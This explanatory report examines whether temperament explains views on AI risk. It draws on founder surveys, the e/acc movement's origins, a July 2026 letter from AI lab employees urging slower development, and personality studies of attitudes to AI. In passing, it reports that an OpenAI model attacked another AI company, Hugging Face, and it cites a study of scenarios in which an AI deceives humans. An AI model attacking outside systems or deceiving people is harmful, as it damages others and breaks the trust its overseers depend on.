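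The difference between business risks and extinction risks is clearer when they are repeated. If a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of success, a founder who can afford to try 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, so persistence is sensible. A civilisation that takes a 5% risk of extinction 20 times has only a 36% chance of surviving them all. Habits that work well for founders and investors would be disastrous if applied to extinction risks. A thoughtful founder could be bold in business and very cautious about extinction, but founders might also apply their usual habits without noticing that the stakes have changed.

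Broockman's survey offers some indirect evidence that founders treat the two kinds of risk differently, though a direct test would ask the same founders about both. Respondents rated their agreement with a statement that government regulation does more harm than good, which referred at random to either business in general or a specific industry. The entrepreneurs' agreement was 0.50 points lower on a four-point scale when the statement was about the financial industry than when it was about business in general, compared with 0.20 points lower for ordinary Democrats. For the pharmaceutical industry, the entrepreneurs' agreement was 0.37 points lower, while ordinary Democrats' agreement hardly changed. The entrepreneurs may have been more willing to accept rules for banks and drug companies because these can do great harm to people outside the firm, or they may have disliked those industries.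 They also strongly supported gun control and universal healthcare, both of which protect other people from misfortune.

Their view that firing should be easier fits this pattern less well, because easier firing moves some of a company's risk onto its workers. But losing a job is far less serious than extinction, and someone can believe that flexible labour markets leave workers better off overall. Overall, these answers are weak evidence that founders distinguish between private and shared risks.

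Researchers have already asked national security experts about shared risk directly. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global AI leadership. The Institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* defines a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, and 40% of respondents thought there was at least a 5% chance of one. Asking for both the probability and the acceptable level separates what people expect from what they would tolerate, which a general question about worry cannot do. If founders answered the same questions, researchers could see whether those who enjoy financial risk accept a higher chance of disaster, expect a lower one, or neither.

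### From founders to the two camps

Recent surveys of investors don't fill this gap. Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* reports that nine in ten investors saw a financial opportunity in responsible AI. The survey is part of a wider project that involved more than 200 venture and growth funds through interviews, events and other research, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Investors who take part in a project on responsible AI probably favor it more than those who don't. Seeing a financial opportunity in responsible AI also doesn't show whether an investor believes that AI could kill millions of people.

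Most founders are not accelerationists. Some famous founders are, but the studies sampled people from thousands of companies, many with no connection to AI. Founders have also funded much of the work on AI safety. Its best-known donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are building AI and have all warned that it could cause human extinction. In 2026, founders took different public positions on the pace of AI.

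Like the founder of a software company, the founder of a safety organisation gives up a secure job, depends on uncertain funding and may fail. Tolerance of personal risk may therefore help to explain who starts organisations in both camps, but explain little about which camp a person joins. Researchers could test this by giving Kerr's questions to founders of alignment organisations and founders of AI companies. Similar scores would suggest that the risk tolerance popularly attributed to accelerationists is a trait of founders in both camps.

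## Self-described accelerationists and the changes of position in 2026

Nobody appears to have published personality test results for people who call themselves e/acc. The evidence is mostly what the movement's leaders have said and written, which reveals a good deal about why they hold their views but very little about the temperament of the ordinary users who adopted the label. Several prominent people called for slower AI development in 2026. Temperament doesn't usually change that quickly, so these changes of position are a little evidence that it doesn't fully determine people's views on AI.

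### A label for beliefs people already held

Guillaume Verdon, tweeting as Beff Jezos, introduced effective accelerationism in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis, some of his peers liked the idea, some criticised it and several asked what it was. The following March, he discussed its origin in a live audio conversation on Twitter with Marc Andreessen and another founder of the movement, known as bayeslord. This report relies only on an informal transcript of that conversation, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), which may contain wording errors.

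The founders had got to know each other in similar conversations, often at three or four in the morning with five to twenty people present. Verdon recalled that they first bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety advocates. They chose the name partly to tease effective altruism. Bayeslord said they had put a joke label on beliefs many people already held, and its popularity surprised them.

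If he is right, people joined e/acc largely because they already held its beliefs. Andreessen's case fits this account. In the conversation, he said he wasn't sure whether he was a full effective accelerationist. He then said he thought society's main problem since the 1970s had been too little growth, and asked whether that was e/acc. Verdon replied, "Nailed it." The Irish Times reported that Andreessen and Garry Tan of Y Combinator had added the e/acc tag to their profiles. Another adherent, writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, had looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He called himself "a radical libertarian at heart" and thought e/acc continued what he used to discuss on the mailing lists of the extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists.

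These are the recollections of a few enthusiasts, and founders have an obvious reason to claim that many people agreed with them all along. Temperament could also have shaped the beliefs long before anyone named them.

Verdon hoped to change people's outlook as well as attract those who already agreed. He said talented friends had become depressed about the future from reading too much LessWrong, and he wanted to spread a more positive culture. This account attributes the safety camp's gloom to socialisation, so it competes with the anxiety hypothesis.

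### What accelerationists say they believe

The founders set out their beliefs in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that the universe favours forms of matter that are good at capturing and using energy, such as life and intelligence. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because competition directs resources towards whatever is useful. They think regulators understand society too poorly to steer it and tend to suppress the variety that lets it adapt.

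The argument for variety relies on Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology. In the founders' summary, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. For example, suppose one economy has two equally large companies growing at 2% and 4% a year, and another has two growing at 0% and 6%. Both economies start with average growth of 3%. After 20 years, the first has grown to 1.84 times its original size and the second to 2.10 times, because the second economy's faster company has come to make up a larger share of the total.

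But in this example the worst company only stands still. If one company's experiment could destroy all the others, more variety would also mean more chances of losing everything. The two camps disagree about whether AI is that sort of experiment, and the theorem can't settle the question. The founders also offer the reassurance that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, and say they have no particular allegiance to biological life. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the ecosystem. People may have good reason to prevent an outcome even if the universe favours it.

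Andreessen cares more about human beings. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he lists Verdon and bayeslord first among the movement's "patron saints" and praises markets and technology as they do, but he insists that these serve people. So two of the movement's best-known texts differ on whether it matters that humans remain in charge. People who want the same policy for such different reasons may also differ in temperament.

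One of at least three reasons accelerationists give for disagreeing with the safety camp is that delay kills people. Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and calls the deaths that result from slowing it down "a form of murder". Even if a year's delay caused 10 million deaths, it would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 800, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today. Somebody who thinks AI almost certainly won't cause extinction, or that delay wouldn't help, can therefore favour acceleration without enjoying risk.

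Another reason is fear of concentrated power. Bayeslord traced his involvement to a paper by Nick Bostrom on the fragility of civilisation, which he took to recommend worldwide surveillance and a world government. He thought wealthy people sympathetic to such ideas were gaining political influence, and he didn't want to live under the result. A third reason is the belief that markets inherently align AI. A defender of the movement in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong discussion, thought this belief was the main difference between the camps. If markets do align AI, a separate effort to make it safe is largely unnecessary.

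People can argue about all three claims without mentioning personality, but accelerationists have sometimes brought it up when discussing their opponents. In the 2023 conversation, Andreessen speculated that the brain has a fear circuit but no equivalent for optimism. Another speaker, Amjad, suggested that rationalists lack discipline in their own lives and therefore want a world government to impose it. Both are theories about how traits draw people to a position, and the speakers offered no measurements. The surveys of LessWrong readers and effective altruists gave mixed results on conscientiousness, the trait closest to discipline.

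### Why people might join

Appetite for risk is the explanation closest to the popular image of the movement. Andreessen says he believes "in risk, in leaps into the unknown", and Verdon granted that embracing variance increased the potential for both harm and benefit. If this appetite drew people to e/acc, members should score higher on risk propensity than other people in technology, and should favour acceleration even when they admit the danger is considerable. But people can praise boldness in a manifesto without being bold themselves. Founders do tolerate more risk than their employees, but founders also created and funded much of the safety camp.

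Adherents' own accounts give more support to libertarian politics as an explanation. If it is right, members should have opposed regulation in other industries before they thought about AI, and they should mind a government slowdown much more than a voluntary one. Andreessen denies that his philosophy is political and says its followers include people on the left and right. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto's long defence of free markets and its attacks on central planning support Meyer's reading. But many LessWrong readers are also libertarians, so libertarian politics alone can't make somebody an accelerationist.

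Critics often suspect accelerationists of self-interest. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Verdon founded an AI start-up called Extropic, as Adams and Hoffman (2024) mention in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*. Masnick and Bode of the technology site Techdirt note that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years while claiming to champion small companies. A June 2026 post there attributes his support for Trump to a desire for access and power, citing how offended he and his business partner were that President Biden wouldn't meet them.

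Many people who used the accelerationist label seemed to be ordinary Twitter users with no financial stake in AI, which is evidence against money as the explanation for the movement. If money did explain it, people should also adopt its views when they acquire a stake and drop them when they lose it. Even among investors, the views may have come first, since someone who already expects AI to go well has more reason to invest in it.

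The remaining explanation is that e/acc began as a reaction against the safety camp. The investor Joe Lonsdale approvingly calls it a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements", and the founders' story about mocking effective altruists supports this account. On this view, people join because they dislike safety advocates, and the movement should grow when those advocates gain influence. Of the four explanations, this one is the best documented for the founders, but it may matter less for people who joined after the label became fashionable. It also doesn't explain why people reacted that way. A dislike of being told what to do could easily have caused both the reaction and the libertarianism.

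### How stable temperaments can produce new positions

If many people change their minds about AI within a year or two, temperament alone doesn't determine their views. It can still affect who changes sides when alarming news arrives. Suppose people support a slowdown when they think the risk of catastrophe is higher than they can tolerate, and that a cautious person tolerates 1%, a typical person 5% and a bold person 20%. If the news raises everyone's estimate from 3% to 10%, the typical person starts to support a slowdown. The cautious person already did, and the bold person still objects.

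To separate these influences, researchers would need measures of risk tolerance from before the news and a dated record of each person's views. In 2026 they had only public statements, and even those often showed less change than the headlines suggested.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, news had emerged that an OpenAI model had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

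The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. These people have much to gain from rapid progress, so they are harder to dismiss as natural worriers than the readers of a website about AI risk.

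Yet the great majority of their colleagues didn't sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the statement, reproduced a count from the first evening:

| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

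LinkedIn numbers are rough. The last row probably overstates Google's share because the signatories included people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company, while the staff figure seems to cover only DeepMind.

The 9.8% share also doesn't measure how many people at Anthropic agreed with the statement. About 10% would have signed if half the staff agreed and one in five of those signed, or if an eighth agreed and four in five of those signed. Some employees may never have seen the statement, and others may have worried about their careers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the launch-day list, in which 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so at least some supporters preferred not to be identified.

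The differences between companies could be a sign of selection. Anthropic's employees signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, as one would expect if people worried about AI prefer to work at Anthropic. But Amodei's signature may also have made signing easier for his staff, and organisers may have had more contacts there. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was missing from the list.

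Many signatories were already working on safety, so they can't have changed their minds. The list includes heads of safety and alignment at several companies, and a DeepMind employee named Xerxes wrote that he had dedicated his career to the subject. It also includes engineers who train new models, a recruiter and salespeople, whose earlier views are mostly unknown. A few comments describe a change. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder.

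People could sign the statement without accepting the safety camp's central belief, because it supported preparing for a possible slowdown and never mentioned extinction. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the wording played down the danger and that "emerging risks" could mean anything from current hacking incidents to the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was worth accepting to get more signatures.

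The letter is therefore weak evidence of conversion, but it shows that the camps' policies can overlap. An OpenAI employee known as viemccoy addressed "my accelerationist followers", promising to oppose a permanent pause and saying that recent events had shown the need for more work on alignment. In September, Rao (2026) summed up an accelerationist argument for restraint in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* with the line "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Accelerationists can thus support going a little slower because they think it is the best way to achieve what they hope for.

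### The executives in September

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he argued AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to keep building it safely, and cited early signs of self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face. His three-step plan included giving outside evaluators nearly the same access to models as employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

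Most of the men who made these endorsements had worried about AI for years. The executives had mainly changed what they publicly said should happen, and when. Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause in 2023. Amodei had published a 38-page warning in January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and the leaders of all three companies had previously warned of extinction. Altman had said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

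Amodei's explanation fits the model in which a person's tolerance for risk stays the same while their estimate of the danger rises. He said that the AI models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. If that is why he did not want to slow down then, his temperament need not have changed.

Musk fits poorly with the idea that risk-takers become accelerationists. In the 2023 conversation, Verdon cited him as a model of what a person could contribute to civilisation, yet Musk called for a pause that same year. One founder is weak evidence of a general pattern, but his case shows that someone can take enormous business risks and still want to limit the risk from AI.

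Andreessen's position seems steadier. In May 2026, Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reported that he had recently dismissed stories of AI job losses as fake and predicted a "massive jobs boom". But he said this before the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't show whether the summer's news affected his view.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, objected in a way that fits the libertarian explanation. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that he told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down on their own, but warned them not to demand regulation in return. He suspected that they feared lawsuits over cyberattacks and wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded that Meta was devoting a growing share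 of its effort to alignment and that alignment could limit how fast it scaled up its models.

Sacks's challenge is fair, since a company that truly fears its next model can stop building it. The companies answer that any one of them that stopped would lose ground to its competitors. Each might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but each does best by racing while the others slow down. Unfortunately, a company that is afraid and a company that only wants to keep its lead would both ask for a slowdown that binds everyone.

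David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that it was "demonstrably false" to treat warnings of extinction as a corporate publicity stunt, since researchers had expressed these concerns for decades. He allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. The long history of the warnings shows that the companies didn't invent them, but it doesn't explain why executives repeated them in September.

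A company can sincerely fear AI and still have political motives for preferring rules that suit it. In October, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #191* that a leak had revealed a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. He considered it weaker than a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and called the situation troubling, even though he had welcomed the July letter.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of belief than essays or posts on X. OpenAI had already paused some training of its most capable models for about two weeks, although Sacks would reply that customers also want reliable products. Outside evaluators with real access could embarrass a company, delay a release or find something that its competitors could exploit. A company that lets them in and delays a release on their advice gives outsiders more reason to believe its stated fears than one that only calls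 for everyone to slow down.

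## Personality and views of AI among people in neither camp

If temperament inclines people towards a view of AI, the link should also appear among people in neither camp. Few members of the public have been to a LessWrong meetup or put "e/acc" in a profile, so a camp's recruiting or influence can't easily explain a link between people's traits and their opinions. The public also varies more than members of a movement, so range restriction is less of a problem. A link between neuroticism and fear of AI in the public would support the claim that anxious people find the danger more credible, although it wouldn't show that they go on to join safety groups.

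Psychologists have studied "attitudes to AI" in many countries, but the phrase covers separate outcomes, such as liking AI, feeling anxious about it and judging a catastrophe probable. A programmer may love her AI coding assistant and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, while her father may find talking machines creepy without ever having thought about extinction. Of the three outcomes, only judging a catastrophe probable comes close to the safety camp's central belief.

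Researchers often merge different worries about AI, partly because these worries tend to go together. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and online tools about reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. The analysis did not go through peer review, and it leaves the other half of the variation to differences between concerns.

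### Liking AI

The most careful test of whether personality is related to liking for AI is small. For *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) developed a 12-item scale running from aversion to enthusiasm and gave it, with a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, to 298 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They registered their predictions in advance, including that neurotic people would like AI less. The correlation between neuroticism and liking for AI was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

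Agreeable people were more positive about AI (*r* = 0.22), and people inclined to believe in conspiracies were more negative (*r* = −0.22). Stein and colleagues think trust explains both results, since most people can't judge an AI system themselves and have to rely on the companies behind it. Age, sex and nine personality measures together accounted for 14% of the variation in attitudes.

With so few people, the true correlation with neuroticism could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.18 and 0.04, and larger studies have found values within that range. Talik (2026), in *The mediating role of positive orientation*, analysed 922 adults from a Polish panel chosen to match the population by age, sex, education and place of residence. More neurotic people liked AI slightly less (*r* = −0.11), and none of the other Big Five traits was related to liking. Talik also measured "positive orientation",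 a mixture of self-esteem, optimism and satisfaction with life. Once he took this into account, the link with neuroticism fell by half and was no longer significant. Perhaps anxious people are a little gloomier about AI because they are a little gloomier about most things. (Talik did not register his analysis in advance, and he removed 102 people as outliers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

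The largest of these samples is Japanese. In March 2025 Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, surveyed 3,689 adults through a survey company, using separate scales for positive and negative attitudes. Neuroticism went with less positive views and more negative ones, and both correlations were again small:

| Study | Sample | Neuroticism and positive views | Neuroticism and negative views |
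|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 298 Americans | −0.07 | – |
| Talik | 922 Poles | −0.11 | – |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3,689 Japanese | −0.17 | 0.14 |
| *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* | 253 Chinese medical students | −0.04 | −0.26 |

The last figure seems to contradict the rest because it implies that anxious students had fewer negative views of AI. Oddly, open and agreeable students in the same study scored higher on both positive and negative attitudes. Both results would make sense if a high score on the negative scale meant that a student rejected the negative statements, as it does in some versions of such scales. Otherwise, medical students in one country may differ from the adults in the other samples.

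Agreeableness has predicted positive attitudes toward AI more reliably than neuroticism has. Its correlation with positive attitudes was 0.21 in Japan and almost the same in the United States, but it did not predict them in Poland. Results for extraversion are less consistent. According to Talik's review, Schepman and Rodway (2022) found that introverts were more positive about AI, whereas in the Japanese data extraverts were very slightly more positive.

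### Feeling anxious about AI

Neuroticism ought to predict anxiety about AI better than it predicts liking for it. Earlier work cited by Talik and Stein's team is mostly consistent with this. Sindermann and colleagues found that neurotic people were more afraid of AI, and Park and Woo found that they reported more negative emotions about it. In one experiment, neurotic people found a humanlike robot eerier after encountering it.

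The questions themselves may produce part of this link. The negative scale in the Japanese study includes the statement "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence." Someone who often feels uneasy will be more likely to agree, whatever they believe about AI. The scale also includes statements that AI makes many errors, is used to spy on people and "might take control of people". Its total score therefore combines everyday complaints, bad feelings and a belief that resembles the safety camp's.

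*The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors* (2022) measured anxiety about AI separately. Its sample was 350 people in Turkey, three quarters of them women, with an average age of 24. Anxiety about humanlike AI was the strongest predictor of negative attitudes, with an absolute standardised coefficient of 0.38. Anxiety about having to learn to use AI came next at 0.21. Of the Big Five, only agreeableness predicted negative attitudes, with a coefficient of 0.12.

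General anxiety may still matter despite this result, because the analysis in *The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors* put personality and AI anxiety into the same model. If neurotic people become anxious about AI and therefore dislike it, controlling for AI anxiety removes this effect of neuroticism. It is also unsurprising that people who are scared of AI have negative attitudes to it.

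Some anxiety about AI may reflect a general sensitivity to danger. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted a national probability sample of 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers about AI. The least concerned group, about 11% of the sample, also saw bad driving as less of a problem in their community than the other groups did. Since driving has little to do with AI, the paper attributes the pattern to a sensitivity to technological risk that underlies both concerns.

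This fits the idea that some people worry about everything, including AI. But some people may just tend to choose the high end of any scale and others the low end. Living in a city could also expose people to both worse traffic and more talk of AI. A personality questionnaire in the same survey would have helped separate these explanations.

### Judging a catastrophe probable

Hardly any of these studies measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey, is typical in measuring concern about things such as an AI robot recommending cancer treatment, AI threatening someone's job, and AI-generated phone calls that trick people into giving away credit card details. Someone could be extremely concerned about all of these and still find the idea of human extinction absurd.

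Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy or permanently cripple civilisation. About half of the participants first chatted with a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were more neurotic or lonelier had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, while agreeable people and those more familiar with technology had more favourable views.

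Saying that one worries about an AI takeover is different from estimating its probability. A calm person who puts the chance at 10% might truthfully deny worrying about it, while an anxious person who puts it at 1% might worry a great deal. If neurotic people agree more often with statements that begin "I worry", they may just be more prone to worry, without thinking a takeover is more likely.

Danger to humanity also appears as a separate attitude in a study of ChatGPT, *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026). The study found that Serbians with negative attitudes to AI in general were more likely to regard ChatGPT as an existential threat. But the participants rated statements about one product and did not estimate the chance of a disaster.

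A few psychologists have asked people to estimate probabilities. In one study, 325 people estimated the likelihood of scenarios, based on Nick Bostrom's work, in which an AI deceives humans. Among those who said they knew something about machine learning, the estimates and plausibility ratings were related to the "Dark Triad" of manipulativeness, callousness and narcissism. However, an AI could deceive people without killing them, and people who know about machine learning are not typical of the public.

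PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a representative German survey in which people rated many future uses and effects of AI. How likely they thought a scenario was had little or no correlation with how risky or beneficial they found it. This finding is more about scenarios than about people, but it is a reason not to assume that whatever predicts dislike of AI also predicts a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

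The missing study would not be hard to run. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked about 1,500 British adults to describe existential risks in their own words, and weighted the answers to represent the population. A ten-item personality test and a question about the probability of extinction from AI would add a couple of minutes to a survey like this.

### Risk-taking, systemizing and politics

Evidence on the other traits is thinner. Stein and colleagues found that people high in psychopathy, a trait that includes thrill-seeking and low anxiety, liked AI slightly less (*r* = −0.12), the opposite of what they had predicted. The difference disappeared after controls for other traits. This is some evidence against the idea that thrill-seekers tend to like AI, but psychopathy also includes callousness, so it is a poor measure of willingness to take risks. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial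 intelligence* measured risk aversion directly, but its measure of neglecting AI's dangers overlapped strongly with simple questions about liking or disliking AI, so that measure too may reflect enthusiasm more than beliefs.

None of the studies with Big Five results above used the Autism-Spectrum Quotient or another measure of systemizing. The nearest substitute is the technology scale in Guingrich and Graziano's survey, which measures interest in and experience with new technical systems. People who scored high on it were more optimistic about AI. If systemizers resemble them, systemizing on its own should incline people slightly away from the safety camp, although people can enjoy technology without liking abstract systems.

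The evidence on worldview is clearer than the evidence on temperament. *Conditional Values* (2026) compared predictors of attitudes to AI across many countries and found that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology was the most consistent. The link held in most settings but varied in strength. Dropping this belief from the model lowered its AUC by about 0.02. This means that if the model were given pairs of one randomly chosen supporter of AI and one randomly chosen sceptic, it would rank the supporter higher in about two fewer pairs per hundred. The model's other questions presumably made up for much of the lost information.

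Belief in science probably differs more between the public and the two camps than between the camps themselves. The same is probably true of interest in strange technologies, which many LessWrong readers share with accelerationists. The safety camp's distinctive claim is that AI differs from earlier technologies, and a question about science in general can't measure agreement with that claim.

The link between political attitudes and views of AI depends heavily on what the AI is used for. Jovančević and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who valued order and obedience to authority were much more supportive of AI for surveillance but only slightly more supportive of self-driving cars. In their own Serbian sample of 472 people, the same outlook was associated with more negative attitudes toward AI among men and more positive ones among women. This reversal needs replication before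 it can support a theory.

One study reportedly found that neurotic and agreeable people were more supportive of strict AI regulation. Agreeable people also generally like AI more, so people can like AI and still want rules for it. The traits that draw people to a movement campaigning for regulation could therefore differ from those associated with disliking AI.

### From a weak correlation to an unusual group

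If neuroticism correlates at 0.15 with concern about AI, close to the Japanese figure for negative attitudes, someone one standard deviation above average in neuroticism will be, on average, 0.15 standard deviations above average in concern. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, that is 0.12 points. Such a person has about a 56% chance of being more concerned than the average member of the public, compared with 50% for someone of average neuroticism.

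A correlation of 0.15 explains about 2% of the variation (0.15²). The other 98% comes from other things, including measurement error. The Japanese survey measured neuroticism crudely, with two questions, which may have lowered the correlation, but even a true correlation of 0.2 would explain only 4%.

Yet a link this weak can noticeably change the make-up of a group that recruits only from an extreme. If both measures follow bell curves, the average neuroticism of people chosen purely for their concern is

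average neuroticism = *r* × average concern,

with both averages in standard deviations from the public's mean. The most concerned 1% of the public are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in concern, so with an *r* of 0.15 they would be 0.40 above it in neuroticism:

| Group recruits only from | Average concern | Average neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| The most concerned half | 0.80 | 0.12 |
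| The most concerned tenth | 1.75 | 0.26 |
| The most concerned hundredth | 2.67 | 0.40 |
| The most concerned thousandth | 3.37 | 0.51 |

About two thirds of the group drawn from the most concerned 1% would be more neurotic than the public average. A person one standard deviation above average in neuroticism would be more than twice as likely to qualify as a person one standard deviation below average (about 1.4% against 0.6%). If the opposing camp recruited only from the least concerned 1%, the two camps would differ in neuroticism by a *d* of about 0.8, even though the trait explained almost none of the variation in ordinary people's views.

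People join real groups because of their friends, job or free time as well as their concern about AI. If concern correlates at only 0.5 with the combination of factors that decides who joins, and neuroticism affects joining only through concern, the 0.40 difference in neuroticism falls to 0.20. A survey of a hundred members could easily miss a difference that small.

Young men in the 2018 survey of effective altruists were about 0.4 standard deviations calmer than the norm for their age, a gap as large as the one in this example but in the opposite direction. If anxiety draws people towards concern about AI, something else about joining or staying in effective altruism must have favoured calm people more strongly. Alternatively, the public's fear of AI, which neuroticism predicts and which includes shivering at the thought of AI and worrying about spies, may have little to do with the belief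 that leads people to the safety camp.

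## Risk estimates from groups recruited in different ways

People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard University put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at about 50% before the event began. When AI researchers answered almost the same question in 2023, their median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests several reasons for the gap, including a small change in wording and two years of progress in AI, but the most obvious is that the audience had chosen to come. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will rarely give up an evening to hear about it. (The averages were closer, at 50.5% and 16.2%, because a minority of the researchers gave very high figures.)

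The audience may not have differed from the researchers in temperament. Surveys of experts face the same problem, and comparing groups recruited in different ways gives some idea of how large it is.

### The groups and the questions

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers who work on threats to humanity's survival. Attendees filled in a questionnaire in February 2026, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers. These people belong to the core of the AI safety camp.

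AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whatever they think about risk. In October 2023, it reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. It published the next edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that 19,874 invitations for that survey brought in 2,052 responses, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

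The Forecasting Research Institute recruited partly by track record for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included 89 superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. The experts were not a representative sample of their professions. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

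| Group | Asked in | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | 10% |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | The same | None | 5% |
| Tournament's AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
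| Tournament's superforecasters | 2022 | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |

The safety camp and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the last column does not show that the safety camp's estimate of the same risk is 66 times higher. The summit's question covered nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause, and counted a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The tournament counted only extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so this person's answer to the tournament's question would have been much lower.

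The two tournament groups answered the same question at the same time, and the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. The summit attendees and the published researchers can be compared roughly. The summit's question had a deadline, which should have lowered its figure, and included causes other than AI, which should have raised it. But most people at such a meeting consider AI the largest threat, so neither difference is likely to explain all of the gap between 10% and 25%.

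The median estimate among researchers doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents often give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change in the share answering at least 10% can move the median from one to the other. In 2024, that share was 51%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported a share between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question.

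Critics have complained that only some respondents saw the question about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered two questions about such outcomes, drawn from four versions. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other, so the result doesn't depend on one wording.

Some expert surveys can't be compared with the estimates in the table. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, specialists judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. A single bad hurricane can cost that much.

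### Why sceptics seldom attend

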